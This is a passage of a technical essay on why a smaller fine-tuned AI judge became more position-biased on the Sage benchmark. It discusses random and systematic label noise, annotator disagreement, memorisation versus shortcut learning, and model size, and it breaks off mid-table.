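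On Sage's hard set, the same JudgeLRM-7B was inconsistent on 64% of pairs, about four times the rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Good results on pairs like those in the training set are evidently a poor predictor of results on Sage. The two judges may therefore have learned the task about equally well, and the smaller one may have done worse on unfamiliar inputs.

### Differences between the training and the test

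Sage's hard set differs from the JudgeLM data used to train the judges. The JudgeLM answers came mostly from open models of 2023, such as LLaMA and Vicuna, and often differ clearly in quality, while the hard set compares six answers by the same much stronger model. Chen and colleagues also limited both judges' training prompts to 1,024 tokens, but inputs in the hard set average 1,911 tokens, nearly twice that limit.

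If the smaller judge is worse at handling long inputs, it might choose by position more often. This would also fit its slight improvement on the easy set, if the inputs there are shorter. Comparing its IPI on short and long pairs would be a simple check.

The output format may have differed too. The JudgeLRM judges learned to give two scores, whereas Feng and colleagues' printed prompt for their main experiment asks for an explanation followed by A, B or a tie. They print no separate prompt for the fine-tuned judges, so they may have used the same one for every judge. They also don't explain what happened when a judge failed to give a verdict in the requested form. If the software counted every such failure as a win for the first answer, for example, those failures would look like position bias.

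A change of format alone can increase position bias. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7B judge without reference answers, then tested it without and with them. With references, the share of verdicts that shifted towards the first position rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, and consistency fell from 73.5% to 67.8%, even though the extra information should have helped. The training labels were the same in both tests.

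Such a mismatch might also explain why the only decline among the six fine-tuned judges was in the JudgeLRM pair. The other four had all been trained, at least in part, to pick the better of two answers. But a mismatch would affect both JudgeLRM judges, so it can explain the gap only if the smaller one adapts less well to a new format. It also doesn't explain why the smaller judge improved on mathematics and safety, where the format was presumably the same. Feng and colleagues found that changing the prompt made little difference, but they tested this on an untrained 4B model, and all the prompts asked for A, B or a tie. Running both judges again with the prompt from their training would take little work and remove most of the doubt.

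### Differences between the two training runs

The 3B judge was trained at a lower learning rate than the larger judge, which makes it harder to defend the hypothesis that the smaller judge overfitted. A lower rate changes a model less, which should by itself reduce overfitting. Both judges also saw each example only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. If the 3B judge overfitted anyway, its greater tendency to overfit would have to outweigh the effect of the lower rate.

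The lower rate could instead mean that the 3B judge was trained too little to lose its position bias. However, it ended up agreeing with GPT-4's labels about as often as the larger judge did, which is evidence against this explanation. The 3B judge also got worse on the hard set, and too little training would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

The 7B base model had more room to improve on the hard set, which explains part of the gap there, but probably not all of it. On the easy set, the 7B base model was already more consistent than the smaller one, yet its IPI fell four times as far. Unless that difference is due to the choice of questions, something other than room for improvement must have favoured the larger judge.

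Chance in training is harder to rule out with only one judge of each size. The outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the order of the examples and on which outputs the model samples. Repeated runs of Sage on a finished judge don't measure this variation. Two judges could reach the same accuracy and still differ in position bias, because the reward never compares a judge's verdicts on the same pair of answers in both orders. Training several judges of each size, with the same learning rate and different random seeds, would show whether the gap is related to size.

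## Random errors, systematic bias and real disagreement in preference labels

The harm that mistakes in the JudgeLM labels do to a judge should depend on whether they are random or follow a feature of the answers, such as length. Annotators may also give opposite labels because they want different things from an answer, in which case neither label is wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for variation that hides a true label, and treats disagreement from personal beliefs as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the causes of annotator disagreement and separates systematic from random variation.

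### Random errors

Suppose that answer A is better than answer B, and that a labeller who makes no slips chooses A with probability p. Random slips then flip a share e of the labels. A label favours A if the labeller chose A and no flip occurred, or if the labeller chose B and a flip did occur:

P(label favours A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.74, so the better answer still wins on average. This holds whenever p is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the labels carry no information.

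Random errors weaken the evidence. In the example, A's lead over an even split falls from 0.40 to 0.24. If two answers are close in quality, finding the better one takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. A scalar reward model would still rank the answers correctly, but with a smaller gap between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap is 2.2 points for a probability of 0.9 and 1.0 for a probability of 0.74.

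Training sets often have only one label per pair, so the errors have to average out across different pairs. This happens only if the judge learns general rules instead of memorising each label.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this result for direct preference optimisation and similar methods. It treats the training examples as points in two clusters, one for each correct label. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero as long as e is below one half by a certain margin. With N training examples, this margin shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), so going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes it about seven times smaller. The proof assumes idealised data and brief training, so it doesn't give a safe error rate for a real dataset.

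Labellers probably make more random errors when two answers are close in quality. Im and Li model this too. In their model, the chance of a correct label is σ(d/ω), where d is the better answer's true lead in quality and ω is the labeller's uncertainty. With ω = 2, the label is right 88% of the time for a lead of 4, but only 56% of the time for a lead of 0.5. Labels on close pairs still favour the better answer on average, but a judge learns fine distinctions from these pairs, so the errors matter. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that flipped labels on close pairs damaged reward models much more than the same number on clear pairs.

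Ratings are a harder case than comparisons, because random errors can shift them in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, since it goes with more permissive judgements. However, random answers could explain part of the gap. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, which lowers the overall average if most prompts are clearly harmful. The JudgeLM labels, which are scores from 1 to 10, have the same weakness, because a random error on an answer that deserves 10 can only lower its score.

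### Systematic bias

A labeller with a length bias acts as if longer answers earned a bonus:

P(label favours A) = σ(quality lead of A + w × length lead of A)

Here w is the weight the labeller gives to length. Suppose A leads by 1 point in quality, w is 0.8, and length is measured in units of, say, 100 words. The table shows how often the label favours A, the better answer.

| How much shorter A is | Quality plus length bonus | Labels that favour A |
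|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 20% |

When A, the better answer, is 2 units shorter than B, it wins only about 35% of the time. Collecting more labels or fitting them more closely would make a judge reproduce this bias more accurately, because about 650 of every 1,000 labels would favour B. A scalar reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would score B 0.6 points higher than A.

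To resist this bias, a judge has to depart from its training labels, which requires another source of information about quality. It might already know from its original training that an answer is false, or it might be able to check a calculation by reasoning. The hypothesis about the JudgeLRM judges therefore requires more than a larger model that learns better from its data, because if the labels are biased, better learning alone makes the result worse. A held-out test with labels from the same source would also hide any success, since a judge that correctly chose A in the example would agree with only 35% of the labels.

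Developers can supply the missing information themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answers in a training set to add a feature such as jargon or padding, and kept the labels that marked them as worse. After further training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that jargon and padding do not make an answer better.

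It can be hard to tell whether a preference for longer answers is a bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 generally preferred the longer of two answers by the same model to a creative prompt, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. It acknowledges that the longer answers may really have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. On other pairs, most of the judges favoured longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, so the direction of the bias depends on which model supplies the labels.

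Bharadwaj and colleagues separated the effect of a feature from the quality that usually comes with it by asking three people to judge each pair of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In a sample of existing training data, when only one answer contained lists, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. People also tended to prefer lists in the controlled pairs, so the labels may reflect a real preference. Vagueness is a clearer case of bias, because reward models favoured vague answers much more often than people did. But this bias appeared in the trained models, so it doesn't prove that the labels favoured vagueness.

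Labels from GPT-4 seem to depend on style more than labels from trained annotators do. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested reward models against three sources of labels, with and without a correction for length and formatting. The correction changed the results substantially for GPT-4's labels and for votes from Chatbot Arena users, but hardly at all for the trained annotators, who followed detailed guidelines. The three sets of labels cover different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the JudgeLM labels also come from GPT-4, so they are likely to have some style bias.

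### Real disagreement

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer, 30% prefer a short one, and all of them label by their own preference. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, 70% of the labels will favour the detailed answer. The formula for random errors gives the same figure when everyone prefers detail (p = 1) but 30% of the labels are flipped by accident. A judge is trained on the same pattern in both cases, although no label in the first dataset is wrong. Better reasoning could not reveal which answer is right in the first case, because that depends on who is asking.

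Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of answers. Leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

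The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers errors that some annotators may have missed or minded less than others did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers. Even when two answers differ in length, annotators can disagree because someone was careless, so the table probably understates random error.

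The table also doesn't clearly separate disagreement from bias. If most annotators want more detail, the labels as a whole will favour longer answers, as a biased labeller's would. Whether those labels are wrong depends on whether detail is a legitimate standard for the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a case between disagreement and error. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each applies their reading consistently, so asking them the same questions again would not reveal a problem. But if the developers meant only one of these readings, the other annotator's labels are wrong for their purpose. The developers would need to write clearer instructions, because annotators who took more care would still read the word differently.

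### How often people agree

Agreement rates give a rough upper limit on random error. If a comparison has one correct verdict and two labels are each independently wrong with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 for e = 0.2.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rate for people who judged the same pairs twice. Ten participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, repeated the comparisons three days later, and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases. They did so in 74% of cases where their first preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. That gap is consistent with slips being more common on close pairs, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

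Most published agreement figures compare labels from different people. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier sets of human comparisons. Wu gives 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports almost 80%. The last column of the table shows the error rate that would explain each figure if all disagreement were random error.

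| Labels compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same person after three days, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 0.20 |
| Two people, AlpacaFarm | 66% | 0.22 |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 0.25 |
| Researcher and annotator, HH-RLHF | 63% | 0.25 |
| Two people, *TaP* | almost 80% | 0.11 |

These error rates are approximate, partly because some of the studies allowed ties. They are also too high wherever people really want different things. Stable differences in taste should make people agree with themselves much more often than with others. The first row shows little sign of this, since people agreed with their own earlier choices only slightly more often than people in most of the other studies agreed with one another. But the study in the first row had only ten people and used different questions from the others.

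*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does show the pattern expected from real disagreement. Annotators rated how similar the two answers in each pair were. They agreed only weakly with one another (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but each gave stable ratings when the same pair came up again later with the answers reversed. Judging similarity is a different task from judging quality, so preferences may be less stable.

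Feng and colleagues also ran their consistency test on people. Twenty graduate students judged answers to 50 questions, with an IPI of 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set. The two orders of each pair went to different students, so these figures combine individual students' inconsistency with disagreement between students. They can't be compared directly with an AI judge's IPI, which comes from one judge seeing both orders. The hard-set figure corresponds to about 67% agreement, in line with most of the table.

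The students' TOV on the hard set was 6.5, of which the inconsistent pairs alone would account for about 5.0. The rest could arise even if each student had a consistent ranking. If one student prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, their combined verdicts form a circle.

AI labellers agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* reports agreement above 90% between different models. This could mean that the models make fewer random errors or that they share the same biases.

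### The choice-blindness experiment

Wu tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had selected on a new page and asked them to justify their choice. In four cases per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

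Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected answer in its place, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the choice and left the original label unaffected, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants also saw only one answer on the second page and had to remember the other. Wu had AI raters classify the justifications and checked their work by hand. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the justification described the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that the choice had some basis in the text. In 21%, it described the answer swapped in, and in 35.5% it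 was too vague to match either.

The experiment does show that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch wrongly recorded labels. Scoring bugs can also go unnoticed. Wu cites one in UltraFeedback that researchers found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a better clue to the quality of the labels, but the low agreement could reflect random errors, different standards or pairs of responses that were close in quality, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

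### Which kind of noise the JudgeLM examples show

The label on the egg example, one of three that Feng and colleagues print, could be a random slip or the result of a length bias. Grading the pair several times with GPT-4 would help tell these apart, since a random slip should not recur every time. Removing the irrelevant questions from the longer answer would then show whether its length had raised the score.

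The two perfect scores for the article titles may mean that GPT-4 scored only the titles and ignored the text that followed. The mansion example looks most like real disagreement, because the prompt doesn't ask for anything in particular and both replies are reasonable. The dataset has only one labeller, GPT-4, so the disagreement here is with Feng and colleagues.

GPT-4's sensitivity to the order of the answers may cause errors in about 7% of the labels. Position bias is systematic, but if the answers are in random order, the resulting errors are unrelated to their content and act as random errors for a scalar reward model. A judge that reads both answers together could also learn GPT-4's slight preference for the second one. Apart from that preference, a 7% error rate lowers a probability of 0.9 only to 0.84, so it should do little harm unless the judge memorises the wrong labels.

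## Overfitting: memorised labels and learned shortcuts

Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller JudgeLRM judge overfitted to quirks of its training data. A judge can overfit by memorising individual labels, including wrong ones, or by learning a shortcut, such as "prefer the longer answer", that predicts the labels without measuring quality.

Memorised labels and learned shortcuts affect test scores differently. In an invented dataset, the longer answer is better in seven of every eight pairs, and random errors have flipped 10% of the labels. The table shows how four judges would score on it.

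| What the judge has learned | Agreement with training labels | Agreement with new labels from the same source | Correct verdicts on new pairs | Correct verdicts where the longer answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right rule | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| The right rule, plus every wrong training label | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Every training label, but no rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
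| "Prefer the longer answer" | 80% | 80% | 88% | 0% |

Memorisation produces a gap between the first two columns. A shortcut produces no such gap and is clearly visible only in the last column. The second row shows that memorised errors do no harm on new pairs if the judge has also learned the right rule.

Chen and colleagues report how often their judges agreed with held-out labels, but not how often they agreed with the training labels, so the gap between the two rates is unknown. Harmful memorisation still looks unlikely, because it would have lowered the smaller judge's held-out score, and the two judges scored almost the same. Memorised random errors also can't explain the smaller judge's apparent position bias.

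### What one pass of reinforcement learning can store

The JudgeLRM judges saw each training example only once, and reinforcement learning takes in little information per example. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that methods of this kind learn about one bit from each attempt, because a single reward is the only information the attempt gives about the right answer. With eight judgements on each of 100,000 examples, the training could supply at most about 800,000 bits. The article also cites an estimate that neural networks can store 2 bits per parameter. By that estimate, the smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, could store 6 billion bits, about 7,500 times as much as the training could supply, so it had enough storage.

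These figures don't rule out memorisation. If 7% of the labels are wrong, recording which ones takes only about 0.37 bits per label, or 37,000 bits in total. The lack of repetition is a bigger obstacle, because each pair contributed to only one of roughly 6,250 updates, and later updates could undo its effect. Thousands of different pairs can reinforce the same shortcut, so if the smaller judge did overfit in a single pass, it more likely learned a shortcut than memorised individual labels.

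Supervised fine-tuning leaves more room for memorisation because the model learns from every token of the target text. Thinking Machines gives about one bit per token as a typical figure, so 100,000 explanations of 100 tokens each would contain about 10 million bits. This may be why the clearest hint of overfitting in Chen and colleagues' results came from the supervised 3B judge, whose agreement with GPT-4's labels rose far more than its agreement with human labels.

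Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning overfits in general. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite recent work suggesting that it specialises models to their training examples. They then prove a limit on how far this can go. Suppose a model trains on m questions, and the change to its parameters can be written in C bits. If researchers sample many answers per question, then with probability 1 − δ the model's accuracy on new questions is lower than its training accuracy by no more than about

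√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

A small change to the model has no room to record many individual examples. With 100,000 questions and δ = 0.05, a change of 1,000 bits limits the drop to about 6 percentage points. For a change of 800,000 bits, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it doesn't limit the drop.

Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore compressed the changes from fine-tuning by a factor of almost 15,000 on average. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. So most of the gain in mathematics, programming and the two other areas they tested didn't require memorised examples. Models trained the ordinary way may still memorise more than the compressed models could. The guarantee also assumes that labels for new questions come from the same source as the training labels, so a judge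 that relies on a shortcut could satisfy it.

### Why more parameters should make memorisation easier

A model with more parameters can fit a larger number of arbitrary labels, so the standard expectation is that the larger judge is at greater risk of memorising errors. This conflicts with Feng and colleagues' hypothesis.

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, derives a version of this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. A language model stores its parameters in large matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix with d rows and k columns unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. The added product has only r(d + k − r) values that can vary independently. When d and k are both 2,000 and r is 8, it has 31,936 such values, compared with 4 million in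 the full matrix.

Steele proves that LoRA can't fit every possible set of labels once the number of training examples exceeds r(d + k − r), where r is the rank and d and k are the dimensions of the weight matrix. At rank 8, this limit is 55,936 for a matrix with 3,500 rows and columns. The limit rises with the matrix's dimensions, so a wider model has more capacity to fit wrong labels. The theorem shows only that some sets of labels are impossible to fit, and a particular dataset's labels, including its errors, may not be one of them. It also covers a single matrix, while a real model has many.

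A second result divides the expected error on new examples into three parts, which depend on the number of training examples n, the share of wrong labels η, and a constant α that reflects how simple the right rule is. The parts grow in proportion to the following.

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| The update is too simple for the right rule | r^(−2α) |
| The training sample is limited | rd/n |
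| Some labels are wrong | ηrd/n |

A higher rank reduces the first part and increases the other two, so the best rank is lower when labels are noisy. But the effect is modest. If α is 1, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 40% lowers the best rank by about 11%.

Steele tested the theory by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. When all the labels were correct, the model fitted more than 99% of them after 50 passes at every LoRA rank from 2 to 64. With wrong labels, it could not fit the whole training set at ranks 2 and 4, but came close at ranks 32 and 64 even when 40% of the labels were wrong. This supports the link between the number of adjustable parameters and memorisation, but the base model was always the same size. Steele left a full comparison of LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning to future work.

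In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) varied the size of the model. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible sums, and some of these had random wrong answers. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 hidden units, and Liu and Lu usually trained them for 200,000 passes through the data. Networks with more hidden units memorised the training labels faster.

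The two studies differ on when a model memorises wrong labels. In Steele's theory and experiments, a model learns the general pattern first and memorises wrong labels later, which would make a short training run fairly safe. Liu and Lu's networks started fitting the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest this happened because each update used the whole training set at once, which can give a wrong label more influence than a correct one. The JudgeLRM judges trained in batches of 16, so this explanation may not apply to them.

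### Why memorised errors may do little harm

Larger networks memorised faster in Liu and Lu's experiments, but past a certain size they also did better on new sums. In this pattern, called double descent, a network's error on new examples rises near the size at which it can just fit every training label, then falls again as the network grows further. A common explanation is that a network near this size has to distort its general rule to fit the wrong labels, while a much larger one can fit them separately.

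A related idea is benign overfitting, in which a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new data. The judge in the second row of the invented example does this. Liu and Lu found a partial case in networks trained on sums with 80% of the labels wrong. The networks had learned the rule, but the errors they had memorised made their answers to new sums poor. Keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each hidden unit's weights made the answers nearly perfect.

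With fewer wrong labels, a model can keep the rule without any such repair. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. One example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen those answers. It then began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced almost all of them while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

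Du and colleagues also predicted the first digit of the answer from the model's internal calculations at each layer. For mislabelled sums, predictions from the second layer matched the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. In predictions from the third layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require the model to identify Adam's mentor first. Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal state. The model then became worse at both answering new questions and reproducing memorised wrong answers, so the memorised answers also relied on identifying the mentor.

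The experiments used small models and random errors, and the reasoning they studied was internal calculation, not a judge's written explanations. If the finding also applies to AI judges, it weakens the standard objection to the hypothesis, because the larger judge's greater capacity to memorise would not be much of a disadvantage. It also weakens the hypothesis itself, because memorised errors would not explain the smaller judge's decline.

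Double descent doesn't explain well why the 7-billion-parameter judge improved and the 3-billion-parameter judge declined. Both have billions of parameters and only 100,000 training examples, so by a simple count both are far past the threshold at which a model can fit all its training data. The theory would then predict a gradual benefit from size, not changes in opposite directions.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuned language models

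Pretrained models are a closer comparison for AI judges than networks trained from scratch. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three of them on sentiment classification, question answering and English to French translation. To create wrong labels, the experimenters reversed the sentiment, used the answer to another question, or substituted an unrelated translation. They added no errors to the test sets. Higher scores are better, but the tasks use different scales.

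| Task | Model | No added errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
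| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

On sentiment, the largest model lost the fewest points when 40% of the labels were wrong, but Qwen2 lost more than twice as many as GPT-2, which has a quarter of its parameters. On question answering, GPT-2 lost the fewest points, partly because its score was low to begin with. Llama-2 did much worse with 30% wrong labels than with 40%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

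The experimenters also added typing and grammar mistakes to the inputs while keeping the labels correct. These mistakes did much less harm than wrong labels. They changed scores by less than 3 points in every case but one, in which GPT-2's question-answering score rose by 8.5 points.

The comparison gives the hypothesis only weak support because the three models differ in more than size. They come from different families, and GPT-2 was trained with ordinary fine-tuning while the others were trained with a form of LoRA. Using LoRA on GPT-2 made little difference, however (73.9% instead of 75.5% on sentiment at 40% noise).

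All the wrong labels in this experiment were random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random label errors but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the input. Such errors can teach a model a shortcut.

### Shortcuts and model size

The best-known work on shortcuts and model size is also evidence against the hypothesis. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa et al., 2020) studied image datasets in which an irrelevant feature, such as the background, predicted the label for most images. Once a model was large enough to fit every training label, adding parameters could lower its average error while raising its error on the images where the feature was misleading.

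One explanation for overfitting in large models is that training favours solutions that require memorising few examples. A large image classifier can therefore label most images by their backgrounds and memorise the exceptions. A large judge could do the same by learning "prefer the longer answer" and memorising the pairs in which the shorter one won. It would then score well on its training labels but fail on new pairs in which the shorter answer is better. This mechanism depends on fitting nearly every training label, which a single pass of reinforcement learning is unlikely to do. Pretraining may also give a larger language model knowledge that helps it avoid such shortcuts.

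### Fine-tuned judges as task-specific classifiers

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier", a model that has learned to sort one kind of input and lost much of its general ability. They provide evidence from the dataset used to train the JudgeLRM judges.

To test this, they trained three models on the JudgeLM data. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote out its verdict, and the second was the same model with an output layer that only picked a category. The third was DeBERTa, an older type of language model about one-twentieth the size. On held-out JudgeLM examples, the models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively. Their verdicts were also more similar to one another's than to GPT-4's. On the PandaLM data, the Vicuna model that wrote out its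 verdict scored 72.4% and DeBERTa scored 72.3%.

A much smaller model can therefore learn nearly everything that the JudgeLM test measures. This makes it less surprising that JudgeLRM-3B and JudgeLRM-7B agree with GPT-4's labels equally often. The models might all have learned to recognise real quality, so this doesn't prove that they learned a shortcut.

LLMBar provides better evidence of shortcuts. This benchmark has four sets of adversarial pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Random guessing would score 50%.

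| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs, lowest and highest of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1% to 46.8% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0% | 26.9% to 55.3% |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 93.5% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

JudgeLM-7B scored below chance on all four adversarial sets, which suggests that it favours answers with surface polish. The smaller DeBERTa classifier beat it on every set, so JudgeLM's larger size did not prevent this bias. However, the two models also differ in design and pretraining, and Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent text may come to rate it more highly. If so, some of the bias may predate judge training. Testing the base models on the same pairs would show how much the training added.

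The JudgeLRM judges should also be tested on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Feng and colleagues used these pairs to check Sage, and found that the less consistent of their thirteen general models made more errors on them, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They did not report the same check for the fine-tuned judges. If JudgeLRM-3B learned a surface shortcut that JudgeLRM-7B did not, it should do clearly worse on these pairs.

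Rigidity about the form of the task is a more promising explanation of the smaller judge's decline than a preference for polish. Like a preference for length, a preference for polish would not by itself make a judge inconsistent. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges did badly when the form of the task changed. Prometheus-13B, which had learned to score one answer at a time, reached only 24.6% on the JudgeLM test when it compared two answers directly. The same model, with the same training labels, reached 54.2% on the same pairs when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores.

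The judges also adapted poorly to new instructions. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their original format. Two other judges performed about the same whether or not the prompt told them which aspect of an answer to judge. This could matter for JudgeLRM-3B's results on Sage if it had to answer in an unfamiliar format there. But the judges Huang and colleagues tested all predate JudgeLRM, and none had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

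*JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, shows the same weakness on unfamiliar material. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1% and a later Prometheus judge of the same size scored 34.9%, while a prompted GPT-4o scored 56.6%. But InternLM2-7B-Reward, an equally small scalar reward model, scored 59.4%, so a small model trained on preferences is not necessarily a poor judge. Answer order doesn't affect the reward model, which may explain part of the difference.

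### Length and order after general post-training

A model can become more sensitive to length and order without being trained specifically as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. At each stage, they showed the model 200 pairs of short stories in both orders and measured how likely it was to pick each story.

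The table shows how a story's chance of being picked changes when it is twice as long as its rival. The changes are calculated from estimates that separate the effect of length from the effect of how predictable the writing was.

| Model | Question | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Which is more creative? | +0.3 points | +7 points |
| Zephyr | Which is more creative? | +8 points | +14 points |
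| OLMo-2 | Which is better? | −5 points | −11 points |
| Zephyr | Which is better? | +5 points | +12 points |

Length had more influence after post-training in all four cases, but when asked which story was better, OLMo-2 came to prefer the shorter one more strongly. Post-training therefore doesn't always teach a model to prefer longer text.

Story order also mattered more after post-training. When the question was about creativity, swapping the stories changed OLMo-2's probability by 15 points on average before post-training and by 37 points afterwards. For Zephyr, the change rose from 15 points to 21. These results show that position bias can grow without noisy labels from a judge-training dataset. The study covers only ten story prompts and one model size, so it can't show whether smaller models are more vulnerable.

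Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether each model could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. When asked which was better, OLMo-2 chose the real story at least 97% of the time at every stage. When asked which was more creative, it chose the real story 95% of the time before post-training but only 47–48% afterwards, because it mostly answered "A" whichever text came first.

JudgeLRM-3B may do something similar when it judges factuality or focus in an unfamiliar format. This behaviour would be neither memorisation nor a shortcut learned from the JudgeLM labels.

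## What a larger model may bring: parameters, prior knowledge and reasoning

Feng and colleagues attribute the larger judge's improvement to its reasoning, but larger models usually have three advantages at once. They have more parameters, so they can fit more complicated patterns. They have more prior knowledge, having learned more in pretraining about what makes an answer good. They are also better at written reasoning, the text a judge produces before its verdict. Each advantage leads to a different prediction about faulty labels.

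| Advantage of the larger model | What we should see if it explained the gap |
|---|---|
| More parameters | The larger judge fits its training labels more closely, including the wrong ones |
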